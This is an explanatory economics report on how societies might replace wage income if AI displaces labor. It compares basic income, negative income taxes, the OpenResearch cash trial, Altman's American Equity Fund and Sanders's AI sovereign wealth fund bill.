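# Sharing the wealth if AI replaces human labor: basic income, public equity funds and windfall commitments

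## What happens to household income if AI replaces workers

Most households live on pay from work. If artificial intelligence (AI) can do most of that work for less than a person costs, many people would have no income to buy goods with, even in an economy that produces more than ever. Proposals for that case include universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no work requirement or means test; public wealth funds, which hold shares or other assets for the public and may pay a dividend; and the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to donate part of any extremely large future profits.

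### Wages, capital and the labor share

Economists divide a country's income into the labor share, which workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of shares, buildings, machines, software and land. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model from the maker of the Claude AI systems, puts the US split at about 60 percent for workers and 40 percent for capital. Official statistics give workers a lower share because they cover different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 53.0 percent for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the country. A change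 over time is meaningful only when measured within one of these series.

The split of income between labor and capital matters because capital is distributed much more unequally than the ability to work. Nearly every adult can sell some hours of work, and nobody has more than 24 in a day, but there is no such limit on wealth. According to the essay *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, the richest 1 percent of the world's people own more than the bottom 95 percent. A shift from wages to profits therefore tends to move income from many people to few. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that people with little savings could not support themselves if their jobs disappeared. They add that a much larger share of income going to capital would tend to widen inequality greatly even if many well-paid jobs survived.

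### What cheaper machines do to wages

How far AI shrinks the labor share depends partly on how readily buyers switch from human to automated work. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of automated to human work rises when automated work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work.

Suppose firms spend $60 on human work and $40 on automated work, and the relative price of automated work halves. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as much automated work per hour of human work. Because each unit is half the price, the human share of spending rises from 60 to 68 percent. If the elasticity is 2, firms use four times as much, and the human share falls to 43 percent. If it is 1, the share stays at 60 percent. If the relative price instead falls to a hundredth of its original level, the human share becomes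 94 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.5 percent with an elasticity of 2.

If the elasticity of substitution between human labor and machines is below 1, human work limits output, so cheap automation makes each remaining hour of work more valuable and wages rise faster than output. If it is above 1, labor's share of income falls, though wages may still rise if output grows enough.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, though published estimates lie on both sides of 1. At 0.5, tasks substitute poorly for one another, which protects workers whose tasks remain. Within each task, however, the model treats workers and machines as interchangeable, so the cheaper one does the work, and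 the income from each task that AI takes over shifts from labor to capital. Pay in knowledge work ends up 11.5 percent below its path without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34 percent above. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work is safe by assumption. In the long run, firms can build more machines, which pushes the return on capital back to normal and passes the gains on to wages. Over a few years, capital is scarce and its owners keep more of the gains.

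A smaller share can still be a larger income. The economist Alex Tabarrok works through the arithmetic in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Take an economy that would grow 2 percent a year per person without AI, with 60 percent going to labor. If AI lifts growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is 34 percent higher than it would have been, and the labor share can drop to about 45 percent before workers as a group lose anything. At 10 percent growth it can drop to 28. Tabarrok then asks how large a transfer would keep labor whole under different outlooks:

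| Outlook | Yearly growth | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces little labor and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| AI displaces three quarters of labor income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

These sums hold for workers in aggregate, as Tabarrok says, but not for each worker. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is about $20 trillion with or without AI, so workers as a group need no compensation, but electricians get raises while programmers lose their jobs. To compensate the programmers, a government would have to tax the electricians or find the money elsewhere. The entire gain in output in this scenario, roughly $11 trillion a year, goes to the owners of capital.

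### Lost jobs, lower pay and no jobs at all

The phrase "AI replacing workers" covers situations that call for different remedies. A worker who loses a job and finds a similar one within months needs temporary income, which unemployment insurance provides, and perhaps some training.

Unemployment insurance does not help a worker who finds a new job at much lower pay, so wage insurance suits that worker better. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe a US version for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. For up to two years, it paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The program's authorization has lapsed, and people laid off after June 2022 cannot claim. A negative income tax, which pays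 most to people with no income and less as they earn more, would also top up low pay, regardless of what the person used to earn.

Under full redundancy, no employer will hire a person at a wage that person could live on. Retraining and wage insurance can't help because there is no job to retrain for and no new wage to insure, and unemployment benefits run out. Only income that doesn't depend on a job can support people in this situation. Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Economic Policy Framework* that some measures suited to a temporary shock would do harm in a lasting one, because they strengthen the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it.

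### The tax problem

Governments would have to pay for any of this from a tax system that relies heavily on wages. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* puts income and payroll taxes at 84 percent of US federal revenue. That somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, since income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, but payroll taxes alone raise about 6 percent of GDP by Tabarrok's figure. Other rich countries also draw substantial revenue from taxes on consumption. The Economist's *Free Exchange* column reports that the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, raises about half its tax from labor and 30 percent from consumption. The United States has no national consumption tax.

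A flat 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of national income when wages make up 60 percent of that income, but only 3 percent when they make up 10 percent. Raising the rate can make up for the lost revenue only temporarily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show formally that the most a government can collect from labor, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 percent. They expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue.

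So revenue weakens as need rises, but how badly depends on growth. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI adds a percentage point to yearly productivity growth for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. They assume the government would collect about 15 cents of each extra dollar, against 25.9 cents if the same people earned it in the usual mix of wages and capital income. Federal debt still ends up lower than in the official projection by 49 percent of GDP, compared with 94 percent under the usual mix. The government therefore loses about half the debt reduction that growth could have brought.

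There are two reasons not to rely on that result. The estimate includes no new payments to people who lose their jobs. It also depends on spending for existing programs growing more slowly than GDP, which Congress has not usually allowed. In the mildest scenario, that slower growth accounts for 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction. The outcome would be especially bad if the labor share collapsed while economic growth stayed ordinary, because there would be little new wealth to tax.

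### The United States in late 2026

The labor share is at a record low but has not collapsed, and its decline began before the current AI systems. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and 53.0 percent this autumn, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of national income. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income (*American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, International Business Times, 2026). The share has fallen without a fall in wages. Over the past year, real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent, less than the 2.1 percent rise in output per hour.

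U.S. hiring is slow. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month and gained an average of 71,000 a month over the year. But unemployment fell to 4 percent. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

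The direct evidence on AI is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted AI, so it may have another cause. Davis found that employment in exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022, but wages there have not dropped. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* cites data in which heavy adopters of AI grew their headcount by 10 to 12 percent relative to similar firms, though growing firms may simply spend more on everything, including AI. Korinek and colleagues consider the small overall changes so far consistent with either the effects staying small or a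 large change having only just begun.

Forecasts diverge. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists still forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year and a fall in labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. The experts surveyed attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive, so better models alone will not settle the argument.

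### Anthropic's three tiers

One response to this uncertainty is to tie policy to how severe the disruption becomes. Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, does this by using the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

At around 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic would give Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, starting with the young and the most exposed workers, and would add wage insurance and training grants. The accounts come first because they need years to grow. At around 10 percent, which Anthropic classes as recession-level disruption, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and support regulation to slow displacement, provided the rules bind every firm. If unemployment rose above historical peaks (it reached 25 percent in 1933), benefits would converge on a common floor. For this scenario, Anthropic also lists UBI, public wealth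 funds and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use as candidates for research, without endorsing any of them.

The weak point is the unemployment trigger. Windfall Trust objects that unemployment is a late signal, since people who give up looking, or who never get a first job, do not count as unemployed. This happened on a small scale in November, when payrolls shrank, 178,000 people left the labor force, and the unemployment rate fell. The labor share has also reached its record low while unemployment was at 4 percent, so a rule based on unemployment alone would not have reacted. Anthropic says that governments should also watch participation, wages and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

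The other gap is funding. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which announced the framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship program. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share of whatever follows, but it doesn't name an amount.

### Four questions for any proposal

Any scheme for replacing wages has to specify who pays, what triggers payment, who receives it, and who can stop it. Under extended unemployment insurance, for example, the government pays from a tax base that may be shrinking. A high unemployment rate triggers the extension, sometimes late and unevenly across states. The money goes to people who have lost a job, which leaves out those who never found one. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions and can decline to pass the next one.

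## Universal basic income and the evidence from cash experiments

A UBI needs no trigger, because the money is already arriving when a job disappears. The hard question is who pays.

### Gross and net cost

Paying 250 million US adults $12,000 a year would cost $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. That gross figure overstates how much money the scheme would redistribute, because most people who receive the payment would also pay toward it. For example, someone who earns $60,000 and whose taxes rise by $12,000 to fund the scheme would end up no richer or poorer, but the gross cost still includes their $12,000 payment.

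The table extends the example to five people who together earn $300,000 and pay an extra 20 percent tax on all of it.

| Income | Extra tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | +$6,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $90,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |
| $120,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but only $18,000 moves from one person to another. If the same ratio held for the whole country, a $3 trillion UBI would redistribute $900 billion. The true figure depends on the spread of incomes and which taxes Congress raises.

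*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows that adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the dollar gaps between incomes unchanged. In the table, the gap between top and bottom narrows from $120,000 to $96,000 entirely because of the tax. According to the same paper, a fixed payment also soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. With growth of 10 percent a year, a $12,000 payment would fall from 20 percent of average income to under 8 percent within a decade, unless the law tied it to output.

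The difference between gross and net cost also depends on people having jobs. Suppose AI takes over all the work, and the whole $300,000 goes to one of the five, who owns the machines. A 20 percent tax still funds $12,000 each, but now 80 percent of the gross cost moves between people instead of 30 percent. The other four have only their $12,000, below the US poverty line of about $16,000 for a single person. Paying everyone $36,000, which is closer to a wage, would take a 60 percent tax on the owner. Paying that amount to 250 million adults would cost $9 trillion.

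### A negative income tax with the same floor

A negative income tax could leave all five people in the table with the same incomes as the UBI, while looking much cheaper in the budget. It would pay $12,000 to someone with no income and withdraw 20 cents for every dollar earned, so the payment would run out at $60,000. People who earned more would pay 20 percent tax on their income above that level. The budget would show $18,000 of spending instead of $60,000.

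The program actually costs less if the payment shrinks faster as income rises. If it falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income, it reaches zero at $24,000, and only the person with no income in the example receives anything. But the faster reduction also weakens the incentive to take a low-paid job, because someone whose earnings rise from $10,000 to $20,000 keeps only $5,000 of the increase.

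The two schemes also differ in timing. With a UBI, the government pays everyone first and recovers the money later through taxes. A negative income tax requires the government to know what people earn now, but US tax returns report the previous year's income. Someone who loses a job in January could wait a long time for help unless the government collected income data monthly.

### The OpenResearch trial

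The most detailed US evidence on what people do with regular cash comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, started the project in 2016 and helped fund it, along with other private donors and the National Science Foundation. The trial tested a guaranteed income, which gives regular unconditional cash to a selected group, rather than a full UBI.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a cash experiment in Illinois and Texas. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes in 2019 of no more than three times the federal poverty level, with an average of about $29,900. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

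Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse for research on employment programs, gives the study's design a "high" rating. About 96 percent of participants answered the final survey. The US government ran four randomized trials of a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980, but uneven dropout and misreported incomes make those results hard to trust.

The recipients worked less than the comparison group. In the September 2025 version of the paper, the money lowered labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,800 a year lower, or 5 to 6 percent. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. The household's other income fell by 29 cents for each dollar of payment, or about $3,300 a year in total.

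Vivalt and colleagues' estimates have grown since the first version of their paper. In July 2024 they reported that participation fell by 2.0 percentage points and income by about $1,500, so articles that still quote those numbers understate the effect. Their abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website reports a 4.1-point fall in participation, and another version of the abstract reports an income loss of about $2,000.

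There was little sign that the payments let people hold out for better jobs, retrain or start businesses, as supporters often hope they will. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months, but the jobs they held were no better, and the data rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not measurably more likely to start one. Most of the extra time went to leisure, while time spent on childcare and job search barely changed. Younger recipients may have pursued more education, but the evidence is only suggestive.

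Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. Bartik and colleagues (2024) studied the same participants' finances and found that their assets rose somewhat, but so did their debts, leaving net worth roughly unchanged. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that recipients had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but this faded, and physical health did not improve even though they used more medical care. Reported well-being and financial health also improved in the first year, but these gains disappeared in the second and third.

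### Less work: a cost or a choice?

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. On that reading, the economy loses output, the government loses tax revenue, and each dollar handed out raises a household's total income by only about 71 cents.

The other reading is that recipients chose to work less because they evidently valued the extra time more than the earnings they gave up. Many better-paid people make the same choice after a raise. The cut was also modest, at an hour or two a week.

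Both readings are partly right, but only the first affects the budget. If a national UBI had the same effect, taxpayers would have to cover the lost revenue as well as the payments. Each lost hour of work is expensive while human work limits output, but costs almost nothing if employers no longer want it.

### Other pilots and the Alaska dividend

Smaller experiments have had more favorable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Across the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the share of people with jobs rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

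That average doesn't refute the OpenResearch result. The pilots paid about $12,000 per recipient in total, a third of what OpenResearch paid, and small trials produce noisy estimates. Vivalt and colleagues describe two larger programs with modest payments, neither of which had a detectable effect on employment. One paid $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and the other paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. People may cut back on work only when the payment is large enough to partly live on.

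Campaigners on both sides claim more than this evidence supports. The Economic Security Project, which supports cash programs, reviewed more than 40 pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concluded that cash strengthens employment. But the review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose over the three years in both groups, so without a comparison group, a general recovery would have looked like a benefit of the cash. FGA, which opposes the programs, argues in *Guaranteed Failure* that states should ban them because recipients work less and are no healthier. Those findings match OpenResearch's, but a moderate fall in work is a weak reason for a ban.

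Alaska has something closer to a real UBI. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2018) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work, possibly because residents spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any reduction in work. A trial with 1,000 recipients spread over two states cannot detect such an effect.

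The dividend is permanent and universal but small. In 2019 it was $1,606, about 13 percent of the $12,000 in the example. OpenResearch tested a payment of the right size, but it lasted only three years, and recipients knew it would end. Some may have kept jobs they would have left if the income were permanent, while others may have taken time off because they would have only one chance. It is hard to say which was more common.

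Neither the cash experiments nor the studies of Alaska's dividend test the effects of the taxes needed to fund a UBI. OpenResearch's recipients paid no extra tax, and oil revenue funds Alaska's dividend. A tax on wages would reduce the gain from working, on top of any effect of the cash itself. The studies also cannot show how giving every adult $12,000 would affect national wages and prices. People in both cases could choose to work, so the results are very weak evidence about life in an economy with no jobs.

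### Paying for it from AI profits

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how capable AI would have to be before its profits could fund a UBI. It sets the cost of the UBI at 11 percent of GDP, a little more than the $3 trillion example. In the model, public revenue is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of automation, multiplied by the fraction that the public captures through taxes or ownership. AI profits can fund the UBI if that revenue, minus running costs, is at least 11 percent of GDP.

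If the public captures 15 percent, the owners would have to receive 73 percent of GDP even with no running costs. If it captures 33 percent, a third of GDP is enough.

Nayebi turns this condition into a threshold for how productive AI must be, relative to automation before AI, on tasks that machines can do. The threshold is 5.6 times at roughly today's capture rate of 15 percent and 3.2 times at 33 percent. Full public ownership would lower it to about 1.6 times, a smaller reduction for each additional percentage point captured. A smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP would require 3.3 times at today's capture rate and 1.9 times at 33 percent. The threshold is proportional to the ratio of the transfer to the capture rate, raised to the power 0.66, so doubling the capture rate lowers the threshold by 37 percent.

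These figures depend on the assumptions that the set of tasks AI can automate stays fixed, no new kinds of jobs appear, and the capital stock settles at a constant ratio to output. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.66, so work that only people can do remains important. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test of institutions and does not use it to predict a date.

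The multiples are less reliable than the point about public capture because they depend heavily on how the model represents AI's capability. In the model, greater capability increases the weight of automated tasks in the economy, so their owners get a larger share of income. But in Nayebi's equation it also lowers the output from a given stock of machines, which is odd for a measure of productivity. If AI instead made each machine more productive, an elasticity of 0.66 would shrink the owners' share, just as cheap automation raised the human share of spending in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5. Nayebi rejects that version because it would make AI's capability seem less important when tasks are hard to substitute, which may be a reasonable choice.

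The simple condition holds either way, and governments can act on it before AI improves further. For example, they could add a surcharge to each use of an AI model, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Token Taxes*. This option matters more as taxes on wages bring in less. Monopoly would also increase the profits available to tax, but Nayebi notes that this is no reason to welcome it, since people would depend more on a few companies.

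### The objections if work disappears

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that rich countries already know how to support people without jobs and that more productive technology makes it easier. Most Americans have no job at any given time, counting children, retired people and full-time caregivers. This is a good answer to the claim that society could not afford a UBI, but it doesn't solve the political problem. If AI replaced human labor, fewer people would pay in, and each would pay far more than they got back. A legislature under pressure from these taxpayers could cut the payment, and recipients would have no wages to fall back on.

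Whether a UBI causes inflation depends on how the government funds it and what people buy. Printing the money would push up prices unless output grew to match. Taxes would offset some of the added spending, but total demand would probably still rise because poorer households spend more of each extra dollar. OpenResearch's recipients spent nearly all of their money. Cheap AI production would help limit price increases for goods that machines can make in quantity. It would do little for housing where land is scarce, and landlords there could take part of the payment in higher rent.

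The objections that a UBI weakens reasons to work and is poorly targeted are strongest in the near future and weaken as jobs disappear. In the harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, AI reduces the number of workers by 6 percent, so a UBI would go mainly to people who still had jobs or had never been in the labor force. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes an alternative for that situation, a surcharge on large firms' concentrated AI profits that would fund rebates for workers with little wealth in the most exposed occupations. A UBI's defenders can reply that taxes recover the payment from people who don't need it, and that nobody has to prove that AI took their job, which may be impossible to establish. Targeting would also achieve little if nearly everyone needed help.

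Of the objections to basic income, loss of purpose grows most if AI replaces human labor. The gains in well-being in OpenResearch's cash experiment faded, which is not reassuring, but the experiment did not really test the objection because most recipients could still find work if they wanted it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers meaning and agency ultimately more important than income. He is optimistic that people can find them without being economically useful, but thinks that society has to work out how, and that policy can mostly give it time to do so.

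### Proposals from AI companies in 2026

Amodei's support for UBI is conditional. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor on a large scale, Amodei expects a significant fraction of the labor force to need long-term income support. This could be a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Before that point, Amodei prefers measures that keep people in jobs, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman has moved away from cash alone and toward public ownership.

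Google DeepMind's economists favor a negative income tax. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate 11 policies for their effects on welfare and people's agency, their feasibility, and how well they hold up in different scenarios. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies in conditions that range from mild disruption to an economy without labor. It recommends a phased strategy centered on a negative income tax, along with targeted industrial policy.

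There is a good case for that choice. A negative income tax costs little while most people earn a living, and it expands automatically as earnings fall, even if the unemployment rate hasn't reached a set threshold. If wages vanished, everyone without other income would get the full guaranteed payment, just as under a UBI. But an automated system of several AI agents produced the paper's scores, so the ranking adds no new evidence about how people would behave.

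New cash programs have not yet closed that gap. Google helped fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One recipient, a community college student with a toddler, soon had her mother and sister to support as well. Marketplace does not describe the recipients as people who had lost jobs to AI.

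Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. That would reach displaced workers directly, but only for a year. Anthropic has earmarked $200 million of its $350 million pledge for trials and evaluations of economic policies. It announced the fund in June without giving details of the first pilot.

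## Altman's American Equity Fund and other public ownership plans

A basic income leaves companies and land with their present owners, so the government has to collect the money from them every year. Public ownership plans would instead transfer some of those assets. The best-known such plan for an AI economy is the American Equity Fund, which Altman proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021).

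### Altman's argument and design

The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman expects AI to make most other things cheaper too, because labor accounts for much of the cost at many stages of production. But cheap labor moves income from workers to the owners of capital. Altman thinks that progressive income taxes have handled inequality poorly and will do much worse in such an economy. The essay therefore proposes taxing companies and land, where Altman expects most wealth to end up, and making every citizen an owner.

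Companies would pay in shares because, Altman argues, they can disguise their profits, delay them or book them abroad, while anyone who owns a share gains when its price rises. The case for taxing land comes from the nineteenth-century economist Henry George. A plot near a new train station becomes more valuable without any effort from its owner, and a tax on it doesn't reduce the amount of land.

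Each year, every company above a valuation threshold that Altman leaves open would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and money to all citizens over 18, to use as they liked. The law would stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them, so that no one could trade a lifetime of income for one lump sum.

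### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimates that after ten years the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year. The sum is easy to rebuild:

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
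| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult, for 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

That is slightly more than the $12,000 basic income in the earlier example, but only $5,100 of it is cash. Someone who needs the rest to pay rent has to sell shares, and gets less for them when the market is down. The payments also use up all of each year's tax revenue, so the fund would not accumulate assets.

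The payment would be lower at today's values. Listed US companies were worth very roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, close to the path Altman assumed. Land is harder to value, but if it is still worth $30 trillion, the full tax would raise $2.1 trillion after the 15 percent fall, or $8,500 per adult, including $2,550 in cash. Each $10 trillion change in company values would change the payment by $850.

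The 15 percent is probably too small. Take a plot that costs $100,000 and earns $5,000 a year in rent. Once the tax applies, a buyer who still wants a 5 percent return will pay only about $66,700, because at that price the tax takes $1,667 of the rent and leaves $3,333. Share prices would fall for the same reason. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, Altman's payment after ten years would be about $10,700. Prices would fall less if investors, with few untaxed alternatives, accepted lower returns.

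Altman's estimate is also in tension with the way he would introduce the tax. The full 2.5 percent would apply only once GDP had grown 50 percent from its level when the law passed, which would take growth of about 4.1 percent a year to reach within ten years. That is not very demanding if inflation counts toward the 50 percent. It seems to, because Altman writes that the previous 50 percent rise took 13 years, which fits GDP in current dollars. If inflation is excluded and the economy grows 2 percent a year, reaching the threshold would take about 20 years. Either way, the trigger depends on growth rather than need, so if AI replaced many workers while the economy grew slowly, those workers would wait longest for the full payment.

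### Objections and Altman's replies

Existing shareholders would pay through dilution, the fall in their share of a company when it issues new shares. An investor who owned all of a company and bought no new shares would own 97.5 percent of it after one year and 78 percent after ten. If the company's value grew 7 percent a year, the investor's holding would still grow 4.3 percent a year. This is why Altman wants the tax to stay well below companies' average growth rate. If a company weren't growing, its owners' holdings would lose 2.5 percent of their value each year.

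To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, Altman would base what they owe partly on how much of their revenue comes from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they listed their shares, or eventually pay it in cash. Both rules are reasonable, though someone would have to value companies that have no market price.

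Altman admits a larger problem, that the tax could discourage companies from investing, and offers no solution. A company that kept $1 billion to invest would owe the fund $25 million of shares on it every year, but if it paid the money out to shareholders, it would owe nothing more on it. Companies with excellent projects would probably invest anyway, but those with middling ones might not.

Land needs a valuation too. Altman suggests either federal assessors or local assessments checked against sale prices. If too many sales in an area were far above or below the official values, the government would reassess the other properties there. Most sales include a building, however, so the price isn't the value of the land alone. Altman accepts that the tax may have to cover buildings as well, at a lower rate, which would weaken George's argument because taxing buildings discourages construction.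 Some owners would also struggle to find the cash to pay the tax. A retired couple would receive $10,200 from the land tax, which is what they would owe on land worth $408,000. Couples with more valuable land would have to sell shares or find other money.

Altman proposes a constitutional amendment that sets the permitted range of tax rates, because voters might otherwise keep raising their own payments. Amendments are hard to pass, since they need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but they are just as hard to repeal. A minimum rate would therefore protect recipients, as a maximum would protect taxpayers.

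The essay is weakest on prices. Altman asks readers to imagine decades in which everything, including housing and education, halves in price every two years. At that pace, a $2,000 monthly rent would fall to about $63 in ten years. Altman says technology can deliver this but gives no start date. US consumer prices have risen by more than a fifth since 2021. Robots could make building much cheaper, but the essay's example is a house on land the owner already has. The $13,500 estimate assumes that land values double, so the plot would get more expensive while the house got cheaper. AI could also reduce the cost of diagnosis and teaching, but care would stay expensive as long as patients wanted a person to provide it and that person could earn good money elsewhere.

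### Computing power and OpenAI's wealth fund

In 2024 Altman suggested distributing computing capacity instead, TechSpot reported. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get part of the capacity behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. People who needed money to pay bills would resell it, so the scheme would in effect give them cash, in an amount that depended on the price of computing. A fixed quantity of computing would probably lose value as chips improved, though a fixed share of all capacity might not. Weeks objects in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that compute credits could make people dependent on companies for support they should receive as citizens.

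Altman confirmed the move away from basic income in an interview on April 30, 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks quotes him describing his alternative as collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on April 6, 2026, proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Investing in both is sensible because nobody knows how the profit will be split between AI developers and their customers. A fund would also give a stake to people who own no shares now. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the top 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of all equities.

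OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide who provides the initial money, although Altman had answered that question in 2021. The company calls its ideas "early and exploratory". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, regards the document mainly as marketing.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would require companies to give the Treasury newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then own half. Some coverage, including Moran (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits*, wrongly described the bill as taking profits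 rather than stock.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from large AI models, AI data centers, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robots. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests.

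Sanders's tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares, even to its own employees, although he describes it as one-time. If the fund and private owners each held half of a company worth $900 million, and a new investor put in $100 million for a tenth of it, both existing holders would normally drop from 50 to 45 percent. Under the bill, the fund would stay at 50 percent and the private owners would drop to 40, so they would bear all the dilution from raising money while the fund received half the benefit.

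The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year, which the bill doesn't guarantee. Congress would have to approve each payment, and no payment could force the fund to sell shares. If the fund sold none, companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends, because private owners would receive half.

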